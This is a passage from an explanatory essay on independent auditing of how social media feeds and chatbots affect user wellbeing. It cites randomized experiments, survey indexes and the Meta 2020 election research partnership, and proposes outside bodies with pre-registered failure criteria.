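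Only the company can train two versions of its chatbot and assign them to millions of people, but it has reasons not to publish a bad result. In a 2025 experiment, McCrosky, Stalinski and two co-authors found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks reduced the time people spent on social platforms and the number of adverts they saw. If changes that improve wellbeing also reduce revenue, a company that audits itself has a conflict of interest.

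Self-reports are biased, but many of these biases cancel out when a company compares randomly assigned groups. Meta trusts survey answers enough to rank videos with them, although Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to The Star's *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude or sexual images* (2026).

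Outsiders can do part of the work without a company's permission. They can use browser extensions to rearrange a feed, though not to retrain a company's chatbot, and independent surveys can follow many platforms at once. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* found that bad experiences had mostly held steady up to January 2025, while good ones had increased on some platforms. Such trends show where to investigate, but without random assignment they can't show which design caused them.

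The studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election offer a partial model for cooperation. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, researchers at Meta started the project with two outside professors. Participants in its feed experiments had consented. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* discloses that Meta paid for recruitment and data collection, while the academics found other funding for costs such as research assistants. This arrangement gave outside researchers experiments they could not have run on their own, but it depended on Meta choosing to take part.

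A wellbeing audit would need more independence than that. The company could assign the users and supply the reaction counts, while an outside body chose the questions, collected the answers and published the results whatever they were. The outside body should also write down beforehand what result would count as failure, because a company that could choose among several wellbeing questions and many groups of users could almost always find an improvement somewhere.
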